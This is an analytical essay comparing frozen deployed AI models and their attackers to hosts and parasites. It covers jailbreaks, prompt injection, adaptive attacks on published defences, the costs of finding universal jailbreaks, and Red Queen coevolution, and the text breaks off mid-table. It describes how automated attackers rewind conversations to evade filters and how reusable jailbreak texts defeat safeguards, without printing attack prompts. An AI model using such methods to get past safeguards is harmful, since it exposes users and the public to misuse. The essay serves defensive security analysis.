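# Fixed AI models against adapting attackers, and what host-parasite biology predicts

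## Deployed models, their attackers, and the biology of hosts and parasites

Companies that sell access to AI models usually freeze them before release. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, then stay the same until the company releases another version, often months later. Meanwhile, attackers can keep adapting, because anyone with an account can try an input, see how the model answers, change the input and try again. Machine-learning researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether such attackers must eventually succeed against a frozen model.

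Parasites adapt to their hosts, and the hosts adapt in return. This looks similar to the contest between deployed models and their attackers, and some AI researchers have borrowed directly from the biology. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *R²AI* that AI safety should work as immunity does, through continual exposure to attack. The comparison helps only if the two situations are alike in the respects that matter, so the terms on both sides need careful definition.

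### From training to serving

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network huge amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer uses further examples and rewards to steer the model towards the desired behaviour, which includes refusing some requests. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then freeze the weights and run the model to answer customers' queries, so conversations do not change the weights.

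Why freeze at all? Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gave the engineering reason: training updates are unreliable and can often ruin a model. A developer can test a finished model rigorously and then deploy that same model. Nobody could yet verify in advance that a training algorithm would go on producing good updates indefinitely. (Goodfellow wanted the practice to end all the same, because an attacker who finds one weak point in a fixed model can keep using it.)

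Customers want stability too. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing Claude model name, and an improved version gets a new name. OpenAI gives customers notice before withdrawing a model so that they can test its replacement in their own software. Even a bug fix can make earlier test results unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 the company fixed a bug that had degraded how two of its models understood images, and it advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations.

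A *fixed model* is a deployed model whose weights do not change between releases, even if the filters around it do. OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest", the name for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026, six to nine weeks apart. For business software, it recommends named models instead. A new release also does not retire the old model, so attackers may have much longer to study a given set of weights than the pace of releases suggests.

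### Three layers that change at different speeds

Customers use AI models as parts of larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An attacker faces three layers in such a system: the weights, the filters that inspect inputs and outputs, and the rules on who may use the model and for what.

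Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show that these layers can be separated. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, on general sale, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. An attacker would face a different target in each case, although the weights are the same.

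The filters then changed quickly. Anthropic suspended access to both products soon after launch, when a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

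Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) described another addition in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, which Anthropic had used since June. After each response, the system prompts the model for a brief safety assessment of the conversation. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the assessment comes after the response, it helps Anthropic find misuse that has already got through. None of these changes required new weights, and under Anthropic's naming policy none can have altered the weights behind Fable 5's name.

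Rules on accounts and access apply to people, whatever they type. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers fewer refusals, and OpenAI bases approval on identity, risk and intended use. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. Those who sign in without one drop back to standard access. Stored records also support this layer of defence. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

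All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. An attacker can also run the model without the outer layers and retrain its weights.

### How attackers reach a model

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many requests. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible", and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one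 in a brief initial test.

Researchers score attacks by *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt does. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who can try 500 times on each case will succeed on more than 99% of cases.

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user or operator. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, classes such indirect attacks separately from attacks that a user types in. The distinction matters for the layers just described because the account holder, who is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, is often the victim in a prompt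 injection. Checking the victim's identity does not stop the person who wrote the web page.

The main defence that changes a model's weights is *adversarial training*. The developer generates attacks, adds them to the training data with the correct responses, and repeats the process. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the most promising defences against inputs crafted to make a model misclassify them, but note that it tends to lower accuracy. If the model is fixed at release, its training also can't include attacks discovered later.

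How much an attacker knows about the system makes a large difference. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, including the weights, and can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a mistake. A *black-box* attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Security researchers call the many real cases in between *gray-box*. Goodfellow illustrated the difference with a secure building that has a face-recognition camera and a guard. An intruder who must test disguises at the door risks arrest every time one fails. If the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy, experiment at home, and go to the building only after finding a pair of patterned glasses that works.

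Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on which other models attackers can get hold of. Some attacks *transfer*, meaning that an attacker develops them on one model and they succeed on another. A persistent attacker can also make some progress with queries alone. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get a short hacking-related task done, and it restarted or rewound the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. This was an *adaptive attacker*, one that changes its attack in response to the target's defences. Vassilev and colleagues want all defences tested against adaptive attackers, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

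### Hosts, parasites and coevolution

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and harms it. Biologists who study hosts and parasites count disease-causing bacteria and viruses as parasites. An organism's *genotype* is its genetic make-up, or the part of it that affects the trait in question.

*Infectivity* is a parasite's ability to infect, and it generally depends on the particular pairing of parasite and host. *Evidence for parasite-mediated selection during short-lasting toxic algal blooms* describes an experiment that exposed strains of a toxic alga from two estuaries to strains of its parasites, one pair at a time. Some parasite strains infected every host strain, while others infected only some, and one host strain was infected by every parasite strain. A single infectivity figure for each parasite would have hidden most of this variation. A jailbreak's success rate likewise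 means little unless the model is named.

*The Coevolution of Virulence* (Little, Shuker and colleagues, 2010) defines virulence as the reduction in host fitness (reproductive success) due to infection. A parasite can infect almost every host it meets and do little damage. *The impact of sterility-mortality tolerance and recovery-transmission trade-offs on host–parasite coevolution* distinguishes two ways hosts cope with parasites. Resistance acts against the parasite, while tolerance limits the damage without harming the parasite. A firm increases tolerance when it restricts what a hijacked AI assistant can do without making the assistant harder to hijack.

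*Coevolution* is change in two populations, each of which adapts to the other. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* criticizes the common, looser use of the term for experiments in which one or both parties changed. An attacker adapting to a fixed model is an example of *one-sided adaptation*, not coevolution in the strict sense. Biologists can produce one-sided adaptation in the laboratory by letting a parasite evolve while they hold its host constant. Adaptation between attackers and models becomes reciprocal only over several releases, if developers train each new model on the attacks that beat its predecessor.

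*Back to the future in a petri dish* identifies the relative speed of the two sides as one of the most important features of a contest between host and parasite. Pathogens are typically smaller than their hosts and have much shorter generations, so they can usually adapt faster. Under the Red Queen hypothesis, each side must keep changing just to hold its position. A fixed model's weights do not change between releases, which makes it slower to adapt than any natural host population.

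The correspondence that the comparison relies on looks like this:

| In biology | In deployed AI | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | Attack, such as a jailbreak or prompt injection | Works on some targets and fails on others |
| Infectivity | Attack success rate | Depends on attacker and target together |
| Virulence | Harm from a successful attack | Can be low even when success is frequent |
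| Host genotype | Weights | Constant during the life of one host or one release |
| Immune system | Filters that the developer can update | Can respond to a new threat within that life |
| Host population | The set of deployed models | Variety among the members limits how far one parasite or attack can go |

Many animals have *immune memory*, a stored response to a past infection that makes the next response faster or stronger. A classifier that a developer builds to catch a known jailbreak does a similar job. So a frozen model with changing filters is closer to an animal with fixed genes and a working immune system than to a host with no defences of its own.

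### Where the comparison fails

Human attackers can probably adapt faster than rates of adaptation from biology suggest, and automated attackers faster still. A useful mutation arises in a parasite by chance and spreads mostly through that parasite's descendants, whereas someone who discovers a jailbreak can work out why it succeeded, improve it deliberately and publish it the same afternoon.

Copies of a model are identical, unlike the members of most natural host populations. Every customer who calls Fable 5 by name reaches the same weights, so an input that defeats one copy should defeat them all, unless filters or access rules differ. Biologists and security engineers call this a *monoculture*, a population whose members are so alike that one attack works on most of them. Uniformity also has a benefit that no wild population gets, because a developer who repairs a filter can protect every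 copy it serves in a single update.

Natural selection improves hosts because the susceptible ones leave fewer offspring, but a jailbroken model goes on serving customers as before, and its successor will be no more resistant unless someone at the company notices the failure and acts on it. Sun and colleagues, though enthusiastic about immunity as a model, also point out that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while an advanced AI system might make a catastrophic error that nobody can reverse. Their proposal therefore tries to keep improving one persistent system instead of discarding individuals and replacing generations.

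Developers can foresee attacks and redesign their defences, whereas evolution cannot prepare a host for a parasite its ancestors never met. Anthropic could invite people to attack Fable 5 before releasing it to the public, and could add filters for misuse it expected but had not yet seen. This foresight is the one large difference that plainly favours the defender. Plant breeders have the same advantage over crop pathogens. They breed a variety to resist a disease, the pathogen population evolves to overcome that resistance, and they breed another, in a cycle that began by the 1940s and continues today.

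## The argument that a fixed model must eventually fail

Goodfellow concluded in 2019 that any fixed model, even one with some randomness built in, will always be a "sitting duck", because an attacker who finds one weak point can go on exploiting it. He had image classifiers in mind, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "airplane", and he offered the argument as a research agenda, without experiments. It applies equally to a chatbot or an AI agent if four premises hold:

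1. Some input makes the model fail.
2. An attacker can find such an input at a bearable cost.
3. The input works again when the attacker reuses it.
4. The defender does not change the system first.

The attacker wins if all four are true, so a defender needs to make only one of them false. Most of the evidence gathered since 2019 concerns how much effort the search takes.

### The arithmetic of repeating one mistake

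Researchers usually test a classifier on examples drawn independently from the same source as its training data. Most work on attacks before 2019 dealt with attackers who alter the inputs, for instance by adding a pattern too faint for a human to notice. Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker can also choose each input based on earlier results. In the simplest attack of this kind, which takes no skill, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that picture repeatedly.

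Suppose the classifier errs on a fraction r of ordinary pictures. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. Out of m tries in total, about m − 1/r are then left, and every one of them produces an error. The error rate under attack is therefore about

(m − 1/r) / m = 1 − 1/(rm)

Goodfellow worked this through for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 10,000 in its test set. A classifier that is right 98% of the time with ordinary users has r = 0.02. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries, and the classifier errs on the remaining 9,950. Counting the first mistake, the error rate is 99.51%. As m grows, this error rate approaches 100% for any r above zero.

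To keep the attacked error rate down to 5% with m = 10,000, the classifier would need 1/r = 9,500 according to the formula. So r must be close to 0.0001, which means about 190 times fewer mistakes than before. Goodfellow doubted that any classifier could manage this on many tasks, because some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would get more than one in 10,000 wrong.

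The formula also understates the risk to the defender because it assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of tries. A lucky attacker finds a mistake early and has thousands of tries left to exploit it. The exact average rate is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m)/(rm). At r = 0.0001 it is about 37%, and holding it to 5% requires an r of about 0.00001, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure.

Adversarial training does not help against this attack because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary pictures unchanged or raises it slightly.

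### Randomness, refusal and memory

A defender could randomize the classifier's answers, so that the same picture doesn't always get the same one. The attacker then can't rely on the first mistake and has to keep a running estimate of how often each picture fools the model. But if there is even one picture for which the correct answer is not the model's most likely answer, the model will get that picture wrong at least half the time, and the attacker can keep using it. Goodfellow concludes that randomness alone can reduce the error rate under attack to 50% at best.

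Abstention means letting the model decline to answer when it is unsure, much as a chatbot refuses a request. This lowers r by removing some mistakes. The error rate under attack still climbs towards 100% for any r above zero, so abstention only makes the attacker's search longer.

Goodfellow suggested a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer any it has seen before. The attacker cannot reuse a mistake and needs a new one for each success. New mistakes turn up at rate r, so the error rate under attack cannot exceed r. Goodfellow called this a "hello world" example, the programmer's term for a trivial first exercise, and listed its faults. If two people innocently submit the same email to a spam filter, the second gets no verdict. An attacker can also vary the input slightly, so the defender must reject near-matches too.

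An attacker who has the model's weights can defeat the memory. The attacker can run a copy of the model offline, find 10,000 different inputs that it gets wrong, and submit each one once. No input repeats, so the memory never helps and the error rate is 100%. For this reason, Goodfellow hoped for defences that change unpredictably, so that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date.

The memorisation defence doesn't require changing the model's weights, though. The memory could sit in a separate program in front of the model, so a company could keep its weights frozen and still escape the simplest form of the argument. The "sitting duck" is a system in which nothing changes, and few commercial AI systems are like that.

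### When the attacker wants something specific

The attacker in the CIFAR-10 example accepts any mistake. Real attackers usually want a particular mistake, which is rarer. Goodfellow roughly accounted for this by dividing r by the number of possible answers. With ten categories, r falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the search takes about 500 tries, and the attacked error rate is still 95%. In speech recognition, however, the answer is a whole sentence, and there are so many possible sentences that blind search fails even against an undefended model.

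This reply is weaker for chatbots, even though language models also answer in sentences, because someone who wants help writing malware could use any of thousands of different answers. Attackers also build on near misses and on techniques that others have published, rather than searching blindly, and both raise r well above its natural level.

In November 2026, the testing company Gray Swan held a public contest to break about two dozen AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By Goodfellow's 1/r, that is about 330 messages per break for the hardest model to break and nine for the easiest.

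These averages hide large differences between contestants. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 broke anything. Contestants sent about 1,260 messages each on average, and if every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have broken something. Some contestants presumably gave up early, but skill must also matter, and Goodfellow's calculation doesn't account for it. A single break also gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would.

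### Does a failing input always exist?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tuning their methods to each one. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The team used several kinds of automated search and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

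| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for the first two; 96% for MetaSecAlign, whose inventors had reported 2% |
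| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. On a subset of cases that both attacked, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, as a group, succeeded every time.

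This is strong evidence that inputs that cause failures exist, but weak evidence about how hard they are to find. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and said explicitly that they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. When they attacked filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service can keep private. They also tested most defences one at a time, whereas the developers of the best-protected products layer several.

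Commercial products can show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm tested it for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that target, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

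### A fixed defence that lasted

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The researchers hid three secrets, including an access token, in a developer's instructions to a model, which users do not see. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and revising its approach based on the replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was both attacker and defender, with its built-in safety filters off.

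Most of the defences failed. A screen on incoming messages lasted until round 39 and a set of written security rules until round 49. Of the defences that failed, the two that lasted longest also relied on instructions to the model, and they fell in rounds 247 and 277. In each case the attacker got little or nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round. Most of these defences would have looked sound in a 25-round test.

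Only one defence survived, an output filter written in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Alone or combined with the other defences, it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never a complete secret.

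This fixed defence lasted when the others failed because ordinary code does not take instructions from users, so no attacker can talk it into an exception. The filter also had to look for only a short list of known strings, while a screen on incoming messages has to anticipate every possible wording of a request. No input can make the system break a rule such as "never send this string". Goodfellow's r is therefore exactly zero, and the first premise of his argument is false in this case.

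The scoring also helped the filter. Deep and colleagues counted a leak when a reply contained one of the secrets or a stretch of the instructions word for word, which is almost the same test the filter applied. A reply that gave away a secret in encoded or reworded form would have passed the filter and not been counted, as they acknowledge. So the filter reliably blocked exact copies, but nobody knows whether the secrets got out in some other form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

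Even a perfect filter of this type would do little against jailbreaks because, while a company can list its own passwords, nobody can list every sentence that would help somebody make a nerve agent. The study's advice to keep secrets out of the prompt is more useful, since no attacker can extract what the model never received. A fixed defence can hold indefinitely if the defender can define failure exactly or remove the thing worth stealing. For refusing dangerous help, the question is instead how much effort an attack takes.

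### What the search costs

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to estimate the cost of jailbreaking a model. The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers and public forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) picked the other 500. The requests were for help with threats in five domains, which were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

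| Model, tested July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-picked attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The random attacks are similar to Goodfellow's blind search. One in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise raised the rate for Grok 4.5 to more than three in four. For an attacker interested only in cyberattacks, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

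The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not mean that an adaptive attacker would fail. Timm and colleagues excluded every attack in which the attacker repeatedly queries the live model and adjusts to the results. They did so because of the expense, while noting that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their prices therefore do not cover the adaptive attackers that the argument about fixed models concerns.

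The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend. The automatic grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgement, so the counts are probably too low. However, nobody checked whether the models' dangerous answers were correct.

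The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long experts needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The attacks had success rates of 98% and 89%, respectively.

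The seven-hour figure is for requests about biological weapons, the subject that developers guard most heavily. Another model in the same report took five hours to break on biology but ten minutes on a different kind of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, called time a "pretty rough metric" and credited the gains mostly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In data from one contest, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. At the time of Davies's assessment, his team had broken every model it tried.

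The 40-fold figure compares two models, and later results do not establish a trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's then newest chatbot. The Institute also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, but one would also expect this difference when one team adapts its attacks and the other does not.

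Automation can make an adaptive search cheap. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest filter systems then in use. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and fully succeeded once.

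Those prices leave out most of the expense. The Institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The team also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures.

### Reuse, and whether the defender moves first

Evidence supports the premise that a successful attack works again. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to each request. An attacker who has such a text doesn't need to keep searching.

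Companies retire their models, but a new release makes attackers restart their search only if the developer has worked on the old model's weaknesses. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Timm and colleagues found that the ten expert-picked biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but that Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

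Developers can also respond without a new model. After the jailbreak and suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to it. According to the security company F5 (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify a small number of known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

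FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later. The leaderboard's most impressive zero thus belongs to a system whose developer had just changed its filters but not its weights. In that case the defender adapted, although only after someone had found the attack, so it matters a great deal how long such repairs usually take.

A repair can also be too narrow. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. The underlying techniques still worked on two of the four leading models. Blocking one input makes the attacker search again, but the second search is likely to be shorter because the attacker now knows roughly where to look.

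### Getting caught

Goodfellow's formula charges nothing for a failed try. In practice a failed try may alert the defender, and Goodfellow himself recommended limits on how many queries one user can make. Suppose each try succeeds with probability r, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

r / (r + (1 − r)b)

If r = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, this is about 1%. Without bans, an attacker with these odds would only need to keep trying. With bans, the attacker needs about 100 accounts, so the cost of an attack depends on how hard it is to open accounts under false names. A company can make that expensive by checking passports, but not if it asks only for an email address.

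The automated attack of February 2026 should be easy to detect, because it used hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which were blocked. The AI Security Institute expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because judging each one separately is a poor defence against this kind of attack.

Bans work only on searches the defender can see. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that researchers found jailbreaks on small open-weight models that then worked on leading commercial systems. No ban can interrupt that kind of search. Attacks that transfer poorly still require live probing, so monitoring hinders some attacks far more than others.

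Whether the effort needed to find a jailbreak deters people depends on what they want and what else is available. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. Groups like these can spend days searching for a jailbreak if the result is worth it to them. They can also turn to a less well-defended model, in which case making one product harder to jailbreak mostly protects that product.

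### Certain failure or a price

Failure is certain only if at least one input makes the model fail, the whole system stays the same, and the attacker has unlimited tries. The evidence for the first condition is very strong when the model's task is to refuse to give dangerous help. The other two rarely hold for a commercial service. A fixed model inside such a service is therefore "doomed" only in the sense that an attacker with enough resources can break it, and that may take more than a given attacker will commit.

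A defence that can be broken in principle can still be good security if breaking it takes enough effort. A modern cipher is fixed and its design is public, and anyone could in principle break it by trying every key. People trust it because the search would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this kind of protection as genuine, but they distinguish it from a defence that can be broken by a cluster of ordinary chips running for 24 hours. So far, whenever researchers have measured the money or expert hours needed to break an AI safeguard, the amount has been within attackers' reach. For the best-defended models in FAR.AI's test, researchers have only a lower bound on the effort needed, and it applies only to attackers who do not adapt.

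The cost of finding a jailbreak can also be spread across more people than the cost of breaking a cipher. Breaking one cipher key exposes only the messages sent under that key, but one person can pay to find a universal jailbreak and then give it to everyone. If a search costs $14,000 and a thousand people use the result before the developer blocks it, the cost is $14 each. The premise about reuse matters so much because reuse lets a small group share a cost that would deter most individuals.

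Jailbreaks also vary in what they give buyers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading them by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The flaw that took Fable 5 off the market and the text that unlocked Kimi K3.1 Pro both count as jailbreaks, but they would probably score very differently on such a scale.

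A temporary obstacle can still be useful. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, and that governments and companies can use the delay to prepare. But the delay shrinks if defenders don't change the system. What attackers learn about it stays true, and they can pool that knowledge and automate their search, so attacks tend to take less effort over time. The 40-fold rise in effort between the Institute's two models came after defenders added layers of safeguards and made repairs faster.

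## What models of coevolution predict for a defender that cannot change

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that a species loses ground if it stops adapting while others continue. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. Biologists have since built mathematical models of this idea for hosts and parasites. A fixed AI model corresponds to the special case in which the parasite evolves and the host does not.

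### From fossils to parasites

Van Valen began by plotting, for many groups of organisms, how many members had survived to each age, using a logarithmic scale. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) describes six and a half pages of these curves, most of them close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means a constant risk of extinction, so a lineage that had already lasted ten million years was no safer than a new one. The risk did differ between groups. Early trilobites, for example, died out at about twice the rate of late ones.

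A constant risk of extinction is odd if evolution makes species better suited to their surroundings, since older lineages have had longer to improve. Van Valen argued that a species' surroundings include other species, which are evolving too. When one species gains, others lose, and on average the gains and losses cancel out. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues acknowledge in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence for constant extinction. The broader idea that living enemies can drive evolution without any change in climate or terrain has held up better.

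In the 1980s biologists applied the Red Queen hypothesis to a different puzzle. An asexual female produces only daughters, while a sexual female spends about half her offspring on sons, so asexual lineages should multiply twice as fast and take over. W. D. Hamilton showed that parasites could prevent this. Parasites do best when they can infect the most common asexual lineage, so no such lineage stays common for long. Sexual parents have varied offspring, some of which escape infection. In a 2014 interview with the Royal Society, a researcher who co-wrote *Running with the Red Queen* said that this use had narrowed the definition of the hypothesis.

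*How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* points out that biologists now use the phrase "Red Queen dynamics" for two different processes. In arms race dynamics, better types repeatedly take over both populations, so later attackers also beat earlier defenders. In fluctuating selection, types become common and then rare in turn, and neither side makes any lasting improvement. The difference matters for a defender that has stopped changing, such as a host revived after a long absence. Parasites produced by an arms race would probably overwhelm it, but under fluctuating selection it might do quite well, because the parasites that matched it could have become rare in the meantime.

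Fluctuating selection usually comes from an advantage to rare types, which biologists call *negative frequency-dependent selection*. A type's reproductive success falls as the type becomes more common. Parasites that can infect the commonest host have the most opportunities to reproduce, so they multiply, and the commonest host suffers for it. A host of a rare type meets few parasites that can infect it. (Biologists expect mixed host populations to limit disease for much the same reason.)

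### Two models of infection

How strongly selection favours rare types depends on which parasites can infect which hosts. In *Infection genetics*, Agrawal and Lively (2002) compared the two standard assumptions about this.

In the *matching alleles* model (alleles are alternative versions of a gene), a parasite infects a host only if their genotypes match exactly, so each type of parasite infects one type of host. No parasite is better than another overall. A parasite's success depends entirely on how common its host is, so the model readily produces fluctuating selection.

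The *gene-for-gene* model comes from research on crop disease. In the 1940s, the plant pathologist Harold Flor found that for each gene that can make flax resistant to a rust fungus, the fungus has a corresponding gene that can overcome the resistance. Plant pathologists call the fungal versions that do this virulence alleles, but Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, prefer "infectivity alleles", to avoid confusion with virulence in the sense of harm. A parasite with none of these alleles can infect only hosts that lack resistance, while one with all of them can infect every host. Because some parasites can infect more types of host than others, an arms race can start, with hosts adding resistance and parasites adding infectivity. If infecting more types of host had no drawback, the parasite that could infect the most would take over and stay, so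 theorists usually assume that it has one.

Agrawal and Lively's equations show what the cost does. They simulated hosts and parasites with two genes each. In one case, each infectivity allele halved a parasite's fitness, each resistance allele cost a host 10%, and a full infection halved the host's fitness. Their equations then give these values for the narrowest and broadest types:

| | Narrow parasite (no infectivity alleles) | Broad parasite (both infectivity alleles) |
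|---|---|---|
| Host without resistance | Parasite 1.00, host 0.50 | Parasite 0.25, host 0.88 |
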